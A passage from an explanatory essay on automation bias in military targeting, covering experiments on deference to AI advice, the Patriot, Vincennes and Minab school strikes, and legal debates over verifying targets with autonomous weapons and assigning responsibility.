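| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants who were less confident at first were more likely to change their answer when the robot disagreed. Those who had identified civilians were less likely to change their answer than those who had identified enemies. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their answer in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that communicated through a text box, and in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

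Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust AI, and suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. That would have been difficult, because the robot disagreed in six trials out of 12, and even an independent adviser who is right 85% of the time would disagree in about four with someone who is right 72% of the time. If participants believed the robot was that good, they were right to give way, because such an adviser would be correct in about 69% of disagreements. Their mistake was to assume it was good. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody had told them how often either was right.

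The task was a memory test, and participants did not have to be soldiers. A drone operator can often look at the picture again, but may be under far more stress.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from details of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some of them partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

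People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than the figures for the robot, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice disagrees about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These figures include cases where changing the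 answer was the right thing to do.

In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted switches to a wrong answer separately. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture had enough detail to check that advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences.

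Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. This pattern is close to what the calculation with odds recommends. Their training may explain it, but the cadets also identified more aircraft correctly during practice, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

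The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is harder to interpret. It seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. That would mean the cadets rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is implausible given that they got 77% of the practice aircraft right. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice confirmed an answer they had already given.

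Other evidence is mixed. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no automation bias in an experiment on approving strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study of ethical advice, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them.

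Experts can also defer to wrong AI suggestions within their own field. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

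The studies differ in too many ways to give one rate of overreliance. People seem to defer to a machine most when they are unsure what they saw and the machine appears competent. They resist more when the question is openly moral. This is worrying for targeting because "is that a rifle?" is the kind of question on which people follow a machine, and the answer can settle whether to attack before anyone considers the moral question.

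### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot systems had misclassified an American Navy aircraft as a ballistic missile and a British Tornado with a crew of two as a missile that homes in on radar.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both machine and human failures, beginning with an error in the automated system and continuing because crews habitually relied on its automatic settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew operating the system had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing.

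The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In the Navy investigation's slightly different account, the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members who were expecting an attack interpreted the data to fit and reported that it was descending towards them.

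A rule of always trusting the machine might have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado, and a rule of always distrusting it might have done the reverse. In both cases the crew needed to know how reliable the particular output was. The Patriot's classification deserved little weight because the system's definition of a hostile missile was broad enough to include a friendly jet. The altitude reading on the *Vincennes* deserved a lot of weight because radar is good at measuring whether an aircraft is climbing.

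### What inquiries have found about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but it was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016 and had its own website.

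The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of the details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

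American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, to process intelligence and prioritise targets. The reporting doesn't establish that AI chose the school. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials described a more ordinary kind of overreliance, in which some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

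If the officials are right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was current. It is evidence only if the software would probably have warned them about an outdated record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have records that are out of date in a way that matters. If the software catches 90% of such records, about two remain among the targets without a warning. If it doesn't look for them, all 20 remain, but a target without a warning looks the same to the staff in both cases.

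The experiments with aircraft couldn't have detected this problem. As Kahn and colleagues point out, their test measured whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a system doesn't prompt them.

The case also resembles the three reports that rest on one intercept. A set of coordinates, a place on a priority list and a legal justification may look like three separate reasons to think a site is military. If they all depend on a single old database entry, together they are no stronger evidence than that entry.

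Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, not AI, because humans had maintained the data. That describes the source of the error, but it doesn't excuse a system of checks in which each person could assume the software had done the checking. Legal blame is a separate question. In a non-binding report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike.

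### Remedies and their limits

**Judging before seeing the score.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite a study of meal planning in which such interventions reduced overtrust. But in their own experiments, and in the aircraft tests, participants answered before seeing any advice, and many still abandoned their answers, so an early answer is not enough by itself. It would probably help more if the officer also wrote down a rough probability and the sources behind it. The officer needs an explicit estimate, such as the 20%, to combine with the model's score, and a list of sources would let someone notice that the model had used the same intercept.

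**Showing sources and error ranges.** Cadets responded differently to tested and untested advisers, which suggests that trained people can use information about a system's record. The record has to come from similar conditions, and the screen should show how few cases it covers. If a model has assessed ten civilians at dusk and wrongly flagged four, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If it also flags 80% of fighters, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by between about 1.1 and 6.6. A 20% probability before the flag could then become anything from 21% to 62%.

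More detail doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the experiment reported by the Carnegie Endowment, fuller information removed the gap in people's approval of strikes based on human and machine sources, leaving the two about equal. That is an improvement only if the machine's information deserved as much trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. A plain warning may be easy to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments on classifying tissue samples in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias and carry it into later decisions.

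A program could abstain, showing no score when its inputs are unlike anything in its tests. This removes some bad advice, but officers could take a blank screen as a sign that nothing is wrong, as staff reportedly did over Minab. The display would have to distinguish "not assessed" from "no problem found". Abstaining on hard cases could also lead officers to check the program less when it is wrong, because they would mostly see it being right. According to a research review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more errors of overreliance with systems that are constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varies.

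In the first example with the ridge, a second independent report raised the probability from 50% to 80%, while a repeated report didn't change it. Independence is hard to preserve inside a team. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes flight crews who received incorrect automated cues. These crews made the choice the cues suggested more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and they talked less with one another before deciding. The cues misled individual pilots and weakened their checks on each other. A second reviewer should therefore form a view before hearing the first reviewer's conclusion or seeing the score.

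War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent red team. After Minab, Palantir reportedly built similar tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. This could help if the red team had access to other data, such as the analyst's 2019 note or a recent photograph. If it only reread the same database entry, it would probably find nothing wrong with the school's file.

**Waiting when time allows.** War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes people decide one after another. Twenty teams working at once would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners can prepare many targets in advance. Half an hour is still short if checking a site means finding an analyst in another organisation.

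A delay is useful only if it brings in new evidence. The eight hours of video before the Kabul strike mostly gave analysts more of the same ambiguous behaviour. A few seconds might have been enough for the Patriot crew, because the Tornado's changing path would have given them the missing information. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The planners of the strike on Minab faced no such danger from a building, and they could have compared its file with a current satellite image weeks before the war began.

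## When the decision is made and who must verify the target

The planners of the strike on Minab could have checked the school's file because they knew which building they meant to hit. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will attack. People still make a decision, but earlier and about a kind of target. They choose the features the weapon looks for, how close a match it needs, the area it may search and how long it may keep searching. The weapon then applies those choices to the people and objects it detects.

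Suppose the commander of the army post on the country road launches a small armed drone at 6 p.m. For an hour it will search two square kilometres of farmland and attack anyone its classifier scores at 0.95 or more for "man carrying a rifle". As far as she knows, only insurgents are in the fields. At 6.10 a herder sets out with an old rifle to guard his animals. At 6.25 a shell wounds an insurgent, who collapses unconscious with his rifle across his chest. At 6.40 another insurgent walks towards the post to surrender, holding his rifle above his head. The law protects all three men, but they match the profile, and the commander has made no decision about any of them individually.

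### The four parts of verification

The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari asks when they can carry it out if the weapon picks the target, and divides the duty into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Assessing reliability**, which includes asking whether the information is recent and whether the enemy may have planted it.
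- **Legal characterisation**, or deciding whether the law permits an attack on a person or object of this description.
- **Individuation**, or confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one that the other steps concern.

In a planned strike on a known man, people do all of this during the targeting cycle, and the crew completes the individuation by positively identifying him before it fires. Putting his name on an approved list doesn't replace that identification. Under the Norwegian military manual, troops who lose sight of him must identify him again.

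Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular target because the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to a class of objectives. He finds the same approach in the courts. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about a specific target there and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. By that reasoning, the commander couldn't justify an attack on the herder by showing that insurgents controlled the fields.

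Sari then considers two weapons, starting with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars. It leaves little for the machine to judge because, before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy can then search an area even if nobody knows where the radars are. It identifies a radar by its hostile signal, the same feature that places the radar in the target category, and dives as soon as it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the attack ends.

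Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In normal use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds, divides the attack among them and tracks each one until impact. This version would do much more of the verification. It would use learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it would have to keep tracking the right vehicle from detection to impact. If it also adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the legal category instead of applying the one people had set.

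The last column below applies his scheme to the commander's drone.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Independent version of the SPICE-250 | Drone searching for armed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply known signals; the weapon detects new ones | People supply examples of vehicles; the weapon searches the area | People report who is in the fields; the drone films them |
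| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares signals to a set standard | The weapon compares images to a set standard | The drone scores the rifle but learns little about the man's status |
| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch | People can't complete it, because some armed men are civilians |
| Individuation | The weapon matches one radar and strikes at once | The weapon picks a vehicle and tracks it | The drone would have to establish that this man is a lawful target now |

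In all three cases, some verification remains to be done after launch, because at launch there is no particular target to verify. Sari concludes that the attacker can't fully meet the duty to verify by activating the weapon. The same applies to proportionality, because the commander can't estimate how many bystanders an attack would harm until she knows whether the target is alone in a field or standing at a bus stop.

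Sari sees three ways to handle the remaining assessments. The weapon can send its information back to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessments itself, although he accepts that current AI can't make the value judgments that proportionality requires. Or its programmers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This requires less of the technology but makes the weapon useful in fewer situations, and avoiding all risk to civilian property is hard.

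### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC considers that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, much as some of the rules on mines apply from when a soldier lays one. Because nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC says the user must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose behaviour the user can't understand or predict to firing blind.

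This is a demanding test, and the ICRC thinks users can meet it only under strict limits. One limit is on the type of target. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and will normally still be one in an hour. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the military is using it. If it goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon finds it, the weapon will attack a civilian object that looks the same as it did at launch.

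People are even harder to verify as targets. Someone who steals weapons from a base remains a protected civilian if they plan to sell them, but may be taking a direct part in hostilities if they mean to help the enemy. A camera would record the same theft in either case. States also interpret signs of surrender differently. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a wish to surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise wounded or surrendering fighters could leave no survivors, and that using one may violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be none.

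An invented calculation shows how much the limits on time and area matter. Suppose civilians with rifles enter the commander's two square kilometres at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters during a flight of T hours is

1 − e^(−0.5T)

The chance is 39% for an hour and 4% for five minutes. If the search area is four times as large and four times as many armed civilians enter it, the chance for an hour rises to 86%. Raising the drone's threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 wouldn't change any of these figures, because each of these civilians really is carrying a rifle. The formula therefore includes the area and the duration as well as the score.

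### Where the two accounts part

Sari thinks the ICRC is asking for something impossible. If the law reserves every legal assessment to humans, and one of those assessments can't take place until the weapon has found its target, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't, since it wants a treaty to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

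The ICRC could reply that if a commander has good grounds to believe that everything able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target, then whichever one it strikes will be lawful too. The captain of a warship might be able to establish this about incoming missiles on the open sea. Sari would answer that the weapon still has to recognise the object as a missile, and that this is part of verification and not just a technical task. But here they disagree mainly about what to call the machine's role, since both accept that people define the class of targets and that the machine may recognise a member of it.

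Sari and the ICRC disagree more deeply about targeting people. Sari finds nothing in the treaty that requires a human to perform each part of verification. He argues that a program would give effect to the presumption of civilian status if it held fire when its confidence was too low. He would even allow a machine to perform all four parts if it could verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian cost. The ICRC holds that a person's status depends on context in a way that no number in a target profile can capture.

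For the commander's drone, both accounts lead to nearly the same answer. Sari argues that, other things being equal, people must verify a target if they can do so more reliably than the machine and it is feasible. Nobody is attacking the post and the drone can transmit video, so someone should look at each man before the drone fires. If the enemy jams the signal, the commander could send a patrol or wait. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon or method would have allowed.

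Sari and the ICRC would disagree about a much better drone, one that could tell the herder from the insurgents and recognise the wounded man and the one surrendering. Sari would permit its use wherever it met the legal standard. The ICRC doubts that such a system is realistic and wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people before anyone develops them further. It points to blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited before armies had used them in battle. Sari better explains what the existing duty requires, since it is difficult to see how anyone could verify that a man is a lawful target before he appears. The ICRC's limits are still the safer rule for the weapons that exist, because they don't depend on a machine detecting that a man's status has changed.

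### What American policy requires

American policy is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and amended in 2017 and 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The January 2023 text, which Sari cites in his 2026 paper, defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, so the human judgment it requires need not include approving each target.

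In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Deveraux (2026) describes the directive as strict about development. Several undersecretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review a proposed weapon. Tests must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the relevant staff must be able to audit it and explain what it does. But Deveraux finds little guidance on using the weapon once the Pentagon has approved it. A commander could have a thoroughly tested drone and still not know what she must establish before sending it out.

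His proposal, which is not official policy, has four pillars:

- **Certification:** the military would train and certify the people who plan missions with these weapons.
- **Authority:** a commander could launch one after certified staff had completed the normal legal planning for an attack. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.
- **Restrictions:** some limits on targets and situations would apply everywhere, and a checklist would make planners set others for each mission.
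- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on the last seconds before a strike. He argues that humans are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it. He and the ICRC agree on when human judgment has to take place, but not on how much is enough. Deveraux would accept a properly planned mission as enough, whereas the ICRC requires the commander to answer for every strike that could follow.

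His idea of control is also very broad. A soldier who lays a mine has chosen the device, the place and the time, yet most states banned anti-personnel mines because those choices didn't protect the people who later stepped on them. The checklist is more useful than the general claim because it could make the commander write down why she expects no armed civilians for an hour, and someone else could then question her reasons.

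### What states agreed in 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of armed conflict governs them. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

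According to a UN transcript, the group adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026, with a set of elements for a future instrument. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft of these elements. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if the user can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and weapons whose operation people can predict, trace and explain.

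The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but objected that it didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. That would rule out the commander's drone whatever its threshold, area or duration.

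An earlier draft, from June, left the dispute between Sari and the ICRC unresolved. It called for the "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which, as Sari points out, could mean that a human must perform every legal assessment, or only that a human must answer for how the assessments are made. Under the June draft, human control also did not need to be constant or direct. Several delegations had complained that the idea of appropriate human control was too vague.

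States argued about the definition as well. The June draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by their operator. The United States and six other countries had used the same three verbs in a 2023 proposal. Supporters of requiring all three want to exclude existing weapons that they consider lawful, such as homing missiles. Critics say a force could then escape the rules by having someone press a button to approve whatever the machine proposes. The June draft excludes a weapon if the people carrying out the attack determine its specific target. The range of systems a future instrument covers could depend on whether a hurried click counts as determining the target.

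Agreement on the elements didn't settle their legal force. According to another UN transcript, Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. In November the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the conference didn't agree to a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026.

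Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Broad support in the General Assembly doesn't give the experts a mandate under the convention, where a few states can block the majority by objecting. As of December 2026, the agreed elements guide further talks but are not binding on any army.

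### Finding out who chose the target

Any rule about human control is hard to enforce if investigators can't establish who or what selected a target. Suppose they find fragments of a drone beside the herder's body. A pilot may have steered it into him. An operator may have chosen him on a screen, and the drone then followed him without a radio link. Or the drone may have found and selected him by itself. The crater and the fragments could look the same in each case.

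Knowing the weapon's model might not help investigators, because many weapons have several modes. The manufacturer of the SPICE-250, for example, says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack another target when it can't find the assigned one. Investigators would need the mission settings, the video and a record of commands, all of which the attacker usually holds. Even a complete record might show only that an operator pressed "approve", not whether he had looked at the targeted man.

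*UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules*, a news story republished by ICTJ, a transitional justice organisation, reported in August 2026 that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of "killer robots" on the battlefield. The ICRC does say that autonomous weapons are already in use, but its definition includes mines and automatic missile defences. It is harder to confirm that a machine chose a particular person. The draft requirement for traceability would help if it made forces keep records of the settings and commands for each strike, though outsiders would still depend on the attacker to release them.

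### Who answers for a badly set threshold

Suppose engineers test a weapon in open country near a front line, where 95% of the people who score above 0.8 are fighters. They make 0.8 the default threshold. A commander later uses the weapon around a market town without changing the setting, and there only 60% of the people who score above 0.8 are fighters. If the weapon attacks 20 people, about eight will be civilians, while the test results would have led her to expect one.

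The June draft keeps states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible because "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". It doesn't specify how to divide the blame among them. That depends on who controlled each choice and what they knew.

The commander chose the place and the time. If the instructions included a warning that the setting was for open country, she had reason to know that the weapon wasn't verifying its targets well enough. But if her superiors told her only that it was "95% accurate", and she had no feasible way to learn more, she may have acted reasonably on the information she had. Under the British manual, anyone with any discretion over how to carry out the attack is responsible for precautions. This includes a commander who can adjust the threshold or refuse to launch.

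The designer chose the number but didn't plan or decide on this attack, so the duty to verify targets doesn't fit the designer well. A designer who concealed poor test results would be much more blameworthy than one who documented the limits. In either case, national law on fraud, negligence or military contracts may offer a clearer basis for liability than the law on attacks.

**The state** bought the weapon, approved it and trained the people who used it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that they must repeat the review if a modification or machine learning changes how the weapon selects targets. A review that covered only open country did not justify using the weapon in a town. The state is also responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, whether or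 not a court convicts anyone.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because it generally requires more than an honest mistake. The duty to verify also requires only every feasible effort, so a wrong answer does not by itself breach it. The engineer may have tested carefully, the reviewer may have relied on those tests and the commander may have followed her training, and the weapon could still have killed eight civilians. A state can reduce that risk before launch by naming one person who must approve the threshold for each type of terrain, and by requiring the commander to confirm that the mission stays within the approved terrain. If the weapon then attacks the wrong people, investigators can at least find out who accepted a threshold of 0.8 for a market town and on what evidence.
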